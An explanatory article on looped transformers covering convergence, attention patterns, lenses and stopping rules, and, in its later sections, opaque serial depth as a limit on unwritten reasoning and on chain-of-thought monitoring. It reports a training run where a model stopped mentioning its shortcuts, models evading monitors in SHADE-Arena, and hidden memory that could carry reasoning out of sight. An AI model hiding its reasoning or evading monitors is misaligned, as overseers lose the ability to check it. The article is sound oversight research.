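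| Huginn | about 32 | yes | settles | 0.24, but the equation doesn't hold |
| Retrofitted Llama | about 32 | yes | settles | 0.48 |
| Parcae 770M | about 8 | yes | settles | below 1 by design |
| Ouro 1.4B | 4 | no | keeps drifting | equation doesn't hold |

Two other retrofitted models had spectral radii of 0.45 and 0.52. If the linear equation fully described the update, multiplying the distance by 0.48 in each loop would leave about 0.3 per cent of the original distance after eight loops.

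The figure of 0.24 can't explain why Huginn settles, because Huginn, like Ouro, rescales the residual stream itself, which the linear equation leaves out. Even in the other models, A describes only part of the loop. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that the spectral radius of the full loop, including attention and MLPs, is generally larger than that of A.

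Blayney and colleagues also compared designs in untrained 12-layer models. Most settled with re-injected input, and none did without it. The exception was Ouro's arrangement of rescaling steps, which was unstable either way, so the missing input may not be the only cause of Ouro's drift. In one design without re-injection, the state vector grew so long that each loop's addition barely changed its direction, which made the state appear to converge when measured by cosine similarity.

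Ouro's steps from one loop to the next do become small, but shrinking steps can still add up to any distance, as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do. This is why a looser test gives a different result for some versions of Ouro. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) counted a token as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter the size of its first. Over six loops, 93 to 96 per cent of tokens settled in Ouro-2.6B, but only 10 to 19 per cent in Ouro-1.4B, the version that Blayney and colleagues used. In three models that re-inject the prompt, 98 to 100 per cent settled.

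### A fixed point for every layer

Suppose the loop in the opening example has two layers, one that halves the state and one that adds 3. Once the loop has settled, the state is 3 after the first layer and 6 after the second, then 3 and 6 again. The state still changes from layer to layer, but each layer produces the same value on every pass through the loop.

The same holds for any number of layers. If running layers 1 to 4 returns a state to where it began, then running layers 2, 3, 4 and 1 on the state after layer 1 also returns that state to where it began. Each layer therefore has its own fixed point, and the state cycles through these points. Blayney and colleagues plotted the states of the retrofitted Llama in two dimensions, and the later loops lay on top of one another.

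The attention patterns then have to repeat too. A layer uses the same query and key matrices in every loop, so if its input hardly changes, its attention scores hardly change either. Blayney and colleagues proved a limit of this form:

change in pattern ≤ (M κ / √d) × change in state

M is an upper limit on the size of the layer's input, κ is the size of its combined query and key matrices, and d is the length of a query. In all four models, each layer's pattern was highly similar across the first eight loops, although Ouro's patterns diverged in later loops.

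To follow attention over many loops, they used a mixing score, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention in a text of T tokens:

mixing score = 1/(T − 1) × sum over i from 2 to T of H(i) / log(i)

H(i) = − sum over j of w(i, j) log w(i, j)

Here w(i, j) is the weight that position i gives to position j. Dividing by log(i) corrects for later positions having more tokens to read from. The score leaves out the first position because it can attend only to itself. In the "Paris is in" example, the weights at "in" were 0.844, 0.042 and 0.114. Their entropy H is 0.52 and log 3 is 1.10, so this row contributes 0.48. It would contribute 1 if the weights were uniform and 0 if a single token had all the weight, whether that token was a sink, the previous word or the position itself.

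In the retrofitted Llama, each layer's mixing score quickly became constant. A layer's attention pattern in one late loop of such a model is therefore a good guide to its pattern in other late loops, but not to the patterns of other layers.

A layer's attention in the first loop can be a poor guide to its attention in later loops. Olszowiec and colleagues gave models passages that state the answer to a question, and measured how much the last token attended to that answer in the final looped layer. In the first loop, no model gave the answer more weight than it would get if attention were spread evenly. By the third loop, Ouro-1.4B had increased this attention sixteenfold, to about twice the even level.

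The heads kept their general roles across loops. Olszowiec and colleagues summarised where each head attends with eight statistics, then compared how much a head changed across loops with how much different heads differ. The ratio was between 0.02 and 0.44, and a ratio of 1 would mean that a head had no stable identity. A head can evidently keep its role but find the relevant fact only in a later loop. In a model whose hidden state hasn't settled, a head may also copy different content with the same attention pattern, because the value vectors change with the state.

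### Each loop resembles a whole model

Ordinary models mix information between tokens in some layers and refine a prediction in others. Blayney and colleagues found that looped models mostly repeat these stages in each loop rather than spreading them over all the loops. For each loop, they took the mixing scores of its layers and any opening and closing layers, and compared them with the scores of an ordinary model. The average correlation was 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae and 0.47 for Ouro.

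In the retrofitted models, the opening and closing layers handle the first and last stages, and the loop repeats the middle stages. Ouro loops its entire stack, so each loop ends with a state close to a next-token prediction. The early layers of the next loop then have to convert that state back, and the logit lens's accuracy falls and then recovers.

Huginn is the exception, with a correlation of −0.24. Blayney and colleagues think this is because Huginn rescales the residual stream in every layer, which prevents the huge values that produce attention sinks. When they removed the source of these values from the retrofitted Llama, its stages no longer resembled those of the ordinary model, which supports their explanation. Huginn's loops are still useful, since probes for the correct answer to multiple-choice questions improved over roughly the first ten loops before levelling off.

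Small models developed similar stages even when only their final output was scored during training, so training each loop to make predictions may not be what makes the stages repeat. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues) found related patterns in models that were deepened during training by duplicating middle layers. Looping the middle layers of such a model multiplied its accuracy on some simple reasoning tasks by up to two, although it had never been trained with loops.

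### Beyond the trained number of loops

Whether the hidden state settles or drifts matters most when a model runs for longer than it did in training. Huginn's performance then stays level or improves, while Ouro's gets worse. Blayney and colleagues found that Ouro's stages also drift away from the ones it learned.

To isolate the effect of stability, they trained small Parcae models in which a single number ρ replaced the matrix A. They used at most 16 loops in training and up to 128 in testing. With ρ at 0.25, the stages and the prediction error stayed steady. With ρ at 1, the state kept growing, the stages drifted, and the error rose when the model ran for more than 16 loops. This is better evidence than the comparison of Huginn with Ouro, because those two models also differ in many other ways.

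Olszowiec and colleagues measured how well each loop predicts the next token of a maths prompt. Ouro-1.4B predicted best at its third or fourth loop, and running it for two more loops than it was trained with lowered its accuracy from 60.5 to 58.0 per cent. Huginn improved from 45.4 to 62.0 per cent over 16 loops, with 95 per cent of the gain reached by loop 8 to 10. The versions of Ouro trained for reasoning mostly did best in the first or second loop. This may not hold when they solve problems, because the test only measured how well they predicted the text of the prompt.

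Re-injection also protects a model from disturbances to its state. Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise at the last prompt token before the first loop. With noise twice as large as the state, Ouro-1.4B refused 25 per cent of safety-related requests instead of 73 per cent, though many of its new responses misread the request or never reached an answer. With noise four times as large as the state, every model that gets the prompt only once produced broken or unrelated text. Models with re-injected input behaved normally even when the noise was fifty times as large. This is largely expected, since they start from random numbers and receive an undamaged copy of the prompt in every loop.

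### Orbits and other exceptions

Some tokens in Huginn do not reach a fixed point. Geiping and colleagues found that the state at the token "3", in a question about a three-egg omelette, kept circling through the same region, which they call an orbit. At the token "wrong" in another prompt, the state moved steadily in one direction. They suggest that such "sliders" could let the model count its loops. Both kinds of path reappeared from different random starting states, so the starting noise is not the cause.

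Such paths are very rare. Blayney and colleagues classified every token in the GSM8K test set and found that about 0.02 per cent didn't reach a fixed point in Huginn. With the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used, which describes a thoughtful assistant, the share rose to 0.14 per cent. The exact figures depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye, but the behaviour was rare with other thresholds too. Even on the prompt with the largest orbit, the stages within each loop stayed much the same. Huginn therefore probably doesn't use orbits for most of its arithmetic.

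Tokens that do settle may need different numbers of loops. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token in Huginn as converged once its state changes by less than 2 per cent per loop. Tokens later in the sequence sometimes converged before earlier ones, and a token's position correlated only weakly (0.14) with the number of loops it needed.

A disturbance can also grow before it shrinks. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a text on which an error introduced at Huginn's eighth loop grew about sevenfold and changed a prediction before later loops reduced it. In 9 of 64 texts, the middle loops amplified errors in at least one direction.

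### Stopping when the state stops moving

If settled loops change little, a model could save computation by stopping once it has settled. FPRM, a small model for puzzles that Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, introduced, has no separate component for deciding when to stop. It runs its block f on the state z until the relative change is below a tolerance:

r = max |z − f(z)| / max |f(z)|

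Here max means the largest entry of the vector. The loop is certain to converge if each pass shrinks the distance between any two states, but demanding too much shrinkage limits what the model can compute. Movahedi and colleagues therefore let training adjust it, and some inputs still make the state oscillate. To deal with these, the model moves only part of the way at each step:

new z = η f(z) + (1 − η) z

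The function f(z) = 6.6 − 1.2z has its fixed point at 3. Starting from 4, the ordinary loop gives 1.8, 4.44 and 1.27, moving further from 3 each time. With η at 0.5, the loop gives 2.9, 3.01 and 3.00. This damping doesn't move the fixed points. FPRM lowers η whenever r has stopped improving for a while. On difficult sudokus, FPRM did better than an earlier looped model of similar size and used less computation.

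*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) applies the idea to language with Attractor Models. An ordinary transformer makes a first guess at the output vector, and a smaller looped network refines it. A numerical solver uses several past states to find the fixed point faster than plain repetition would. During training, the first guess moved so close to the fixed point that removing the loop afterwards did little harm. The number of loops is then a poor measure of how much reasoning an answer needed, because the ordinary layers have learned to do much of the computation.

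A settled state can also be wrong. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) reports that its own model converged to a stable but incorrect grid on a few sudokus, and that FPRM halted on one puzzle at a state that wasn't a fixed point. Conversely, in *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), the undamped loop's decoded answer to one maze was correct throughout, although its state hadn't settled after 1,000 passes.

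A looped language model's top prediction for the next token usually becomes final long before the hidden state stops changing. Olszowiec and colleagues found that in Ouro, Parcae and a retrofitted model, the top prediction after the first loop was already the final one for 76 to 89 per cent of answer tokens. Huginn didn't reach 90 per cent until loop 8 to 11. Ouro's learned exit gate triggered three to four loops after the top prediction was final.

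Part of the reason is that scores can change without affecting which answer leads. If answer A leads B by 2 points and both rise by 5, A still leads by 2. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, calculated how early Huginn and Ouro could have stopped without changing their final multiple-choice answer. Accounting for which answers the score changes favoured made the stopping point earlier by 22 to 34 per cent of the full depth. The calculation uses scores from the last loop, so a running model couldn't use it to decide when to stop. It also only tests whether an earlier answer matches the final one, which may be wrong.

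The number of loops doesn't always match how hard people would find a question. When Huginn used a stopping rule based on output probabilities, it ran 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school maths.

### Reading the state between loops

If a looped model reasons in steps, a lens might show an intermediate result in one loop and the answer in a later one. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in Huginn with problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where 6 should appear before 7. It compared the logit lens with a "coda lens", which passes the hidden state through the model's two closing layers before decoding it.

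The two lenses often gave different results for the same state. After the fourth looped layer, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first looped layer, the logit lens gave mostly numbers and the coda lens gave words such as "answer". This fits with each layer having its own fixed point. Only the fourth layer's output normally goes to the closing layers, so the other layers' outputs need not be in a form the closing layers can decode.

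Lu and colleagues therefore used the layer that worked best with each lens and examined 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly. The intermediate result and the answer both rose quickly in the rankings, with the answer generally ahead. They found little evidence of a hidden chain of thought, but a lens that detects single words could miss steps that the model represents in another form.

Wang and Reid (2026) showed in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* how the choice of lens can hide a step. They gave Ouro-2.6B the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". A Jacobian lens aimed at the model's final output showed only punctuation in the first three loops. A separate lens for each loop, aimed at the end of that loop, showed words for footwear in the middle layers of the first loop and "Italy" in the middle layers of the second.

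The first lens, a Jacobian lens, failed because it is linear, and none of the linear maps that were fitted could carry "Italy" from one loop to the next. Ouro was trained to predict the next token at the end of every loop, so each loop converts its result into something close to a token, and the next loop converts it back. The logit lens is therefore much more accurate at the end of a loop than in the middle. At the ends of loops before the last one, its top word matched the final prediction for up to 92 per cent of tokens.

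Ouro needed more loops for harder prompts. When the prompt asked for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" ranked first after one loop, but the answer to 47 + 38 settled only in the fourth loop. Olszowiec and colleagues, however, found that difficulty had almost no effect on how often predictions changed. The two results are compatible, because an average over all the tokens of a maths solution includes many easy words and could hide a few tokens that need every loop.

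In Huginn, each lens worked only for about the last two loops before its target, though the same concept was readable in almost every loop with the right lens. Two experiments suggest that the model does not store the concept. When Wang and Reid stopped re-injecting the prompt halfway through 16 loops, the unspoken answer's typical rank fell from about 11 to 2,749 within one loop, and then to chance. When they replaced the re-injected prompt with another one partway through, the model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even with only about four loops left.

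Huginn therefore recomputes the concept from the prompt in every loop and would otherwise retain it for only about two loops. The opening example behaves the same way. If we add 5 instead of 3 once the state has reached 6, the next values are 8, 9 and 9.5, and the old fixed point soon has no influence.

Placing lenses unevenly can also create a false trend. With a lens for every fourth loop, concepts seemed to accumulate in Huginn over the loops. With a lens for every loop, the number of readable concepts rose at first and then stayed roughly level until the final layers.

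A concept that can be read from the hidden state may still have no effect on the answer, so *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) combines the logit lens with interventions. *Inside the Loop* (2026) uses activation patching on small models that follow a chain of numbered links. If the state after a given loop holds the current place in the chain, replacing it with the state from a run with a different starting point should change the answer to match. In Ouro, Wang and Reid had to maintain their edits through all the remaining loops, because each new loop tended to restore the original concept. So if a single edit doesn't change the answer, that is weak evidence that Ouro doesn't use the concept.

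Repetition makes part of this work easier, because a tool fitted to one loop often works on others. Wang and Reid's lenses for Huginn's eighth and twelfth loops were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained probes on a reasoning version of Ouro to predict whether its answer would be correct before it gave one. Probes trained on the second or third loop worked equally well on the fourth. Probes trained on the first loop did worse on the fourth, but a probe trained on the fourth worked almost as well on the first as the first loop's own probe. The information seems to be stored in much the same form from the first loop on.

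## How much step-by-step computation can stay unwritten

Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning. This works best when a model has to write down its important steps, but every extra layer or loop lets it do more of them without writing them down. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they require, gives limits on what a model can do without writing. Researchers have also begun to measure the longest chain of operations that fits between one readable token and the next.

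### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists compare a transformer to a circuit, a network of simple gates that each compute one bit from their inputs. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, so it counts the steps that must happen one after another. The class TC0 contains the problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input length n grows. These circuits can use NOT gates, as well as AND, OR and majority-vote gates with any number of inputs, but the number of gates may grow only polynomially with n, for example as n².

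*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains why a transformer that answers immediately stays within this class. A circuit of constant depth can carry out each operation in a layer, such as averaging n vectors, and stacking a fixed number of these circuits still gives constant depth. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but no deeper. The proof assumes the model's numbers have about log n bits. With a constant number of bits, the model falls into a weaker class, AC0, which provably can't compute a majority vote.

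Written steps lift this limit. A transformer can use them to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a general computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records the symbol and the move. It finds the next symbol by adding up the past moves to get the current position on the tape, then attending to the most recent step at that position to retrieve what the machine wrote there.

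| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| about log n | only problems in TC0 |
| about n | only problems that take at most about n² time |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time (PTIME) |

The last two rows apply to an idealised form of attention that averages equally over the highest-scoring positions. Training may not find suitable weights, as with graph search.

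Adding layers also lifts the limit, if their number grows with the input. A transformer that combines cup moves in pairs needs one layer per round of pairing, so 17 layers would be enough for 131,072 moves. At the lengths real models handle, the TC0 limit therefore matters less for problems that can be split up like this than for those that seem to need a long chain of steps whatever the method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give planning a series of actions with uncertain outcomes as an example of the second kind, though the claim that no circuit of logarithmic depth can do this rests on an unproved conjecture.

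### Which of these limits are proved

Theorists have proved that a transformer without written steps stays inside TC0, and that one with polynomially many written steps can solve everything in PTIME. They have not proved that PTIME is larger than TC0, which Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as an open question in August 2026. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) relies on the stronger assumption that TC0 differs from NC1, a class between TC0 and PTIME. NC1 circuits have gates with at most two inputs, but their depth may grow with log n.

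Several assumptions of this kind proved false in autumn 2026. The exponential time hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n variables, takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. In October, OpenAI published an algorithm that is faster than this for every such c. This also refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Results that depended on either version lose that support, although they may still be true.

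Two assumptions about easier problems also turned out to be false: that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes roughly n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes roughly n³. People had believed them mainly because many had tried to do better and failed, according to a note from two years earlier that Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints.

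These refutations concern total running time rather than depth, so none of them shows that TC0 equals NC1 or PTIME. Another October result is closer to these classes. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI's models proved that random choices add no power to computers with logarithmic memory. That proof doesn't settle whether such computers can do more than TC0 circuits.

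P versus NP, the question of whether PTIME equals NP, was still open on 3 December, when Fortnow wrote about it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Answering it wouldn't by itself settle whether TC0 equals PTIME. Fortnow points out that proving P and NP different would require ruling out every efficient algorithm, including every possible set of neural-network weights. Separating TC0 from PTIME is hard for a similar reason, since a proof has to rule out every shallow circuit.

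The evidence for TC0 ≠ NC1 is still somewhat better than a list of failed attempts. A constant-depth circuit can track the order of three cups. David Barrington's theorem shows that if such a circuit could track five, constant-depth circuits could solve every problem in NC1. According to the note on 3SUM, no comparable theorem supports the 3SUM assumption.

### Erasing the reasoning

*Ceiling of a Task* uses the five-cup problem to test the theory on small transformers. The model must combine up to 128 permutations, each one of the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce, so a random guess is right 1.7 per cent of the time. The paper treats that rate as the best any constant-depth method can do on long inputs. At the usual precision, this depends on TC0 ≠ NC1, because if they were equal, some constant-depth circuit would always get the answer right.

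Models that wrote the running result after each permutation solved inputs of every length tested. Models trained to answer immediately did well on short inputs, but their accuracy dropped to chance on longer ones. The drop came at longer lengths in models with more layers. This matches the theory's prediction, but it doesn't show that training found the best use of the layers.

When the researchers erased the written steps of a model that had learned to use them, its accuracy also fell to chance, even on easier sets of permutations that a constant-depth circuit can combine. An erasure test therefore shows how much a particular model depends on its written steps. Another model might solve the same problems without them.

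The same caution applies to the study's results on competition maths. Erasing the reasoning lowered the scores of open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower scores, but shuffling the tokens lowered them as much as erasing the reasoning did. By the end, the text usually states the answer or nearly does, so the last forward pass only has to find it. Sentence order mattered earlier, while the model was still working out the answer.

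### Counting the steps in a small network

Theory that calls both 10 layers and 10,000 layers "constant depth" is little help in comparing real models, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that passes through no readable intermediate result. In an ordinary transformer, tokens count as readable and the residual stream doesn't, so the chain starts and ends at tokens.

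Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can compute a + b and c + d at the same time and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

The paper's worked example is an MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

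| Layer | Multiply by weights | Add up | ReLU | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

The network has 24 weights, but the multiplications within a layer run in parallel and count as one step. The step count is an upper limit, because another circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps. The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size, which is generally intractable to find. Without the size limit, a huge lookup table of every input and its output would make almost any network look shallow.

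Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens.

| Model | Upper limit | At the longest text it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Length makes little difference. Going from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens adds only 140 steps to the largest model.

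Their software estimates the depth in seconds instead of hours, but its estimates are about 28 per cent too high because it misses some ways of shortening the circuit. It gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and the researchers conclude that mixtures of experts probably lower the depth. The comparison exaggerates the effect, though, because the mixture has 28 layers while Gemma has 48, and the researchers used a text of only 512 tokens to calculate the mixture's depth.

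### How the designs compare

The same method shows how the limit grows in other designs. Here L is the number of layers, D the width of the stream, T the number of tokens and C the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers instead of attention | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous thoughts | L × C × (log T + log D) |
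| Unreadable memory kept between conversations | no limit from L, T and D |

Suppose a 60-layer model reads a short prompt and takes 1,000 reasoning steps. If we ignore the logarithms, a standard transformer can do at most 60 serial steps between readable tokens. With recurrent layers, a path can go up through 60 layers and across about 1,000 positions, for a total of roughly 1,060 serial steps. With continuous thoughts, the path can cross all 60 layers at every reasoning step, for a total of 60,000.

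Unreadable memory would remove the limit on how much step-by-step computation can stay unwritten, because a model could store a vector, read it in a later conversation, process it further and store the result. Memory kept as ordinary text doesn't raise the limit, since every stored note is readable.

Recurrent models vary widely in depth, however. Mamba, an alternative to attention, normally updates a hidden state token by token. But its updates are linear, so a circuit can combine neighbouring ones in pairs, like the cup moves, and the depth grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, therefore class Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

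### What counts as readable text

The whole calculation depends on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left this partly to judgement. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted a rule that people could apply before a company trains a model. Under their rule, the outputs at some point in the network count as readable if they meet these conditions:

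- The model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, which can include code and images as well as prose.
- Training hasn't added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens with no meaning in human language.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data, for instance as a code for its own activations.
- Training doesn't send gradients back through the outputs as if they were ordinary activations.

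Continuous thoughts don't count as written steps because they replace words with vectors. Averaged embeddings of several sampled words don't count either, because the model's initial training on text didn't include such mixtures. A written chain of thought counts, even if later training makes it garbled or misleading.

That last result is deliberate, because the architecture and training plan are fixed before training, when nobody can know how legible the text will be. The drawback is that a model can score well while its reasoning is useless to a reader. Sheffield and colleagues accept this and recommend measuring monitorability separately. They also considered counting any small packet of bits as readable, which would be easier to check but would also count invented tokens as readable.

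They call their measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, it is roughly:

NLS depth = L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Both logarithms are rounded up. Most of the steps come from matrix multiplications, which add up about d numbers at a time. The term with S comes from attention, which adds up over the tokens in the text. For a model with 60 layers and a width of d = 8,192, reading S = 131,072 tokens, the logarithms are 13 and 17, so each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps.

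| Model | Calculation | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, run once | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| The same 60 layers, run twice | 2 × 5,160 | 10,320 |
| 120 different layers, run once | 120 × 86 | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, twice as wide | 60 × 90 | 5,400 |
| 60 layers, 1,000 continuous thoughts | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

Doubling the width adds less than 5 per cent to a model's serial depth, while a second loop has the same effect as 60 more layers. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with written reasoning whose serial depth was above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Serial depth has grown slowly because developers have mostly added computation by letting models write more.

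The numbers are comparable only if they use the same definition. This formula gives about 2,000 for Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers and a width of 1,152. That is less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure, partly because Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. A known flaw of their measure is that it gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro an unusually high depth because of some long chains of tiny calculations that probably add little to the model's reasoning.

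### Depth and ability

Opaque serial depth measures how many steps could happen in a row, and a model may use far fewer. In Llama 3.1 70B, the upper half of the layers mostly adjusted the next prediction, and Huginn's answers stopped improving long before it reached its maximum number of loops. Researchers have to test models to find out what they can do without writing out the steps.

*Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) estimates the time horizons of models working without written reasoning. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Among open-weight models, the time horizon doubled with about 30% more layers. If that relationship held generally, doubling the layers would make the horizon about six times as long.

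The researchers aren't very confident in the 1.3, because the comparison had several confounders. For example, open-weight models with more layers also tend to be wider and have more parameters for storing knowledge, so the extra layers may not be the only cause of the improvement. Running the same layers again adds no parameters and may well help less than adding new layers.

A longer time horizon on ordinary tasks also doesn't necessarily make a model equally better at escaping oversight. Joey Yudelson roughly estimated from the time horizons that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade the monitors in SHADE-Arena, a safety test. By this estimate, adding layers improves evasion much less than it lengthens time horizons, though the estimate rests on the same uncertain data.

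It isn't clear how much depth should cause concern. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, once set the threshold at 100,000 serial operations without text. By his count GPT-3 performs about 400 in a forward pass, so a model could loop a network of that depth 250 times without exceeding the threshold. (The NLS formula gives GPT-3 about 8,000, another reason not to mix definitions.) Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, objected to this threshold and seems to think hundreds of layers could already be enough to cause concern. If time horizons grow anywhere near as fast as *Think Fast* estimates, Roger's threshold is too high.

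### Whether loops are worse than layers

When news of Astra's looping came out, some researchers argued that only total depth matters for monitoring, so 32 layers run twice are no harder to oversee than 64 different layers run once. The looped layers may even be slightly easier to oversee, because shared weights restrict what the model can compute. A model like Ouro, which learned to make a prediction after every loop, also gives a monitor more to inspect. The monitor could decode each loop's prediction and flag the tokens where it changed.

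These readouts are a poor substitute for written reasoning, though. They give single words without the argument that connects them, and a changed prediction may only be a change of phrasing. The model's computation also doesn't have to pass through the decoded word, whereas it does have to pass through a token the model writes.

The opposing argument is that a looped model is easier to deepen later. Adding layers to an ordinary model makes all of its training slower and more expensive, and the number of layers is then fixed. A developer can train a looped model mostly at a low loop count and raise the count afterwards, as with Huginn, perhaps after a little extra training. A company under commercial pressure might raise the loop count of a model that was originally no deeper than its rivals.

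How serious this is depends on whether many loops are useful in large models. The evidence so far suggests they often aren't, and developers of large looped models have mostly settled on two loops. But those models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Sheffield and colleagues accept that 60 layers run twice can be no deeper than an existing 120-layer model, but they point out that even doubling the depth would equal years of growth at the usual rate.

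Whether the loops share a KV cache could matter more than the number of loops. Geiping and colleagues also proposed letting all the loops share one cache. A later token's early loops could then read what an earlier token's last loop had stored, so a result could move back down through the network without becoming text. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that the depth of such a design grows in proportion to the number of tokens, as it does with continuous thoughts. In a looped model with a separate cache for each loop, depth grows only with the number of loops, apart from a small logarithmic effect of length.

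The argument that loops are inherently worse at equal depth seems weak. There is a much stronger argument for disclosing a model's maximum loop count and whether its loops share a cache, because outsiders can't work out the depth without both facts.

### Why Astra is harder to monitor

According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's September 2026 system card for Astra reports that the model's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. They think greater depth plausibly contributed. Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it if those were no deeper than GPT-4.

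But this only shows that the explanation fits the public facts. When the looping became known, OpenAI's Pachocki said that monitorability was getting worse for reasons that didn't depend on architecture changes. Training can reduce monitorability without adding layers, as it did in the Google run where feedback on the reasoning made a model stop mentioning its shortcuts. Such a change would not affect NLS depth, because the text still counts as readable.

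OpenAI later found that some architectural changes help models reason without written steps, which makes it more plausible that depth played a part. But a model that can reason without writing down its steps may still write them. To separate the causes, researchers would have to compare models with the same training that differ only in depth.
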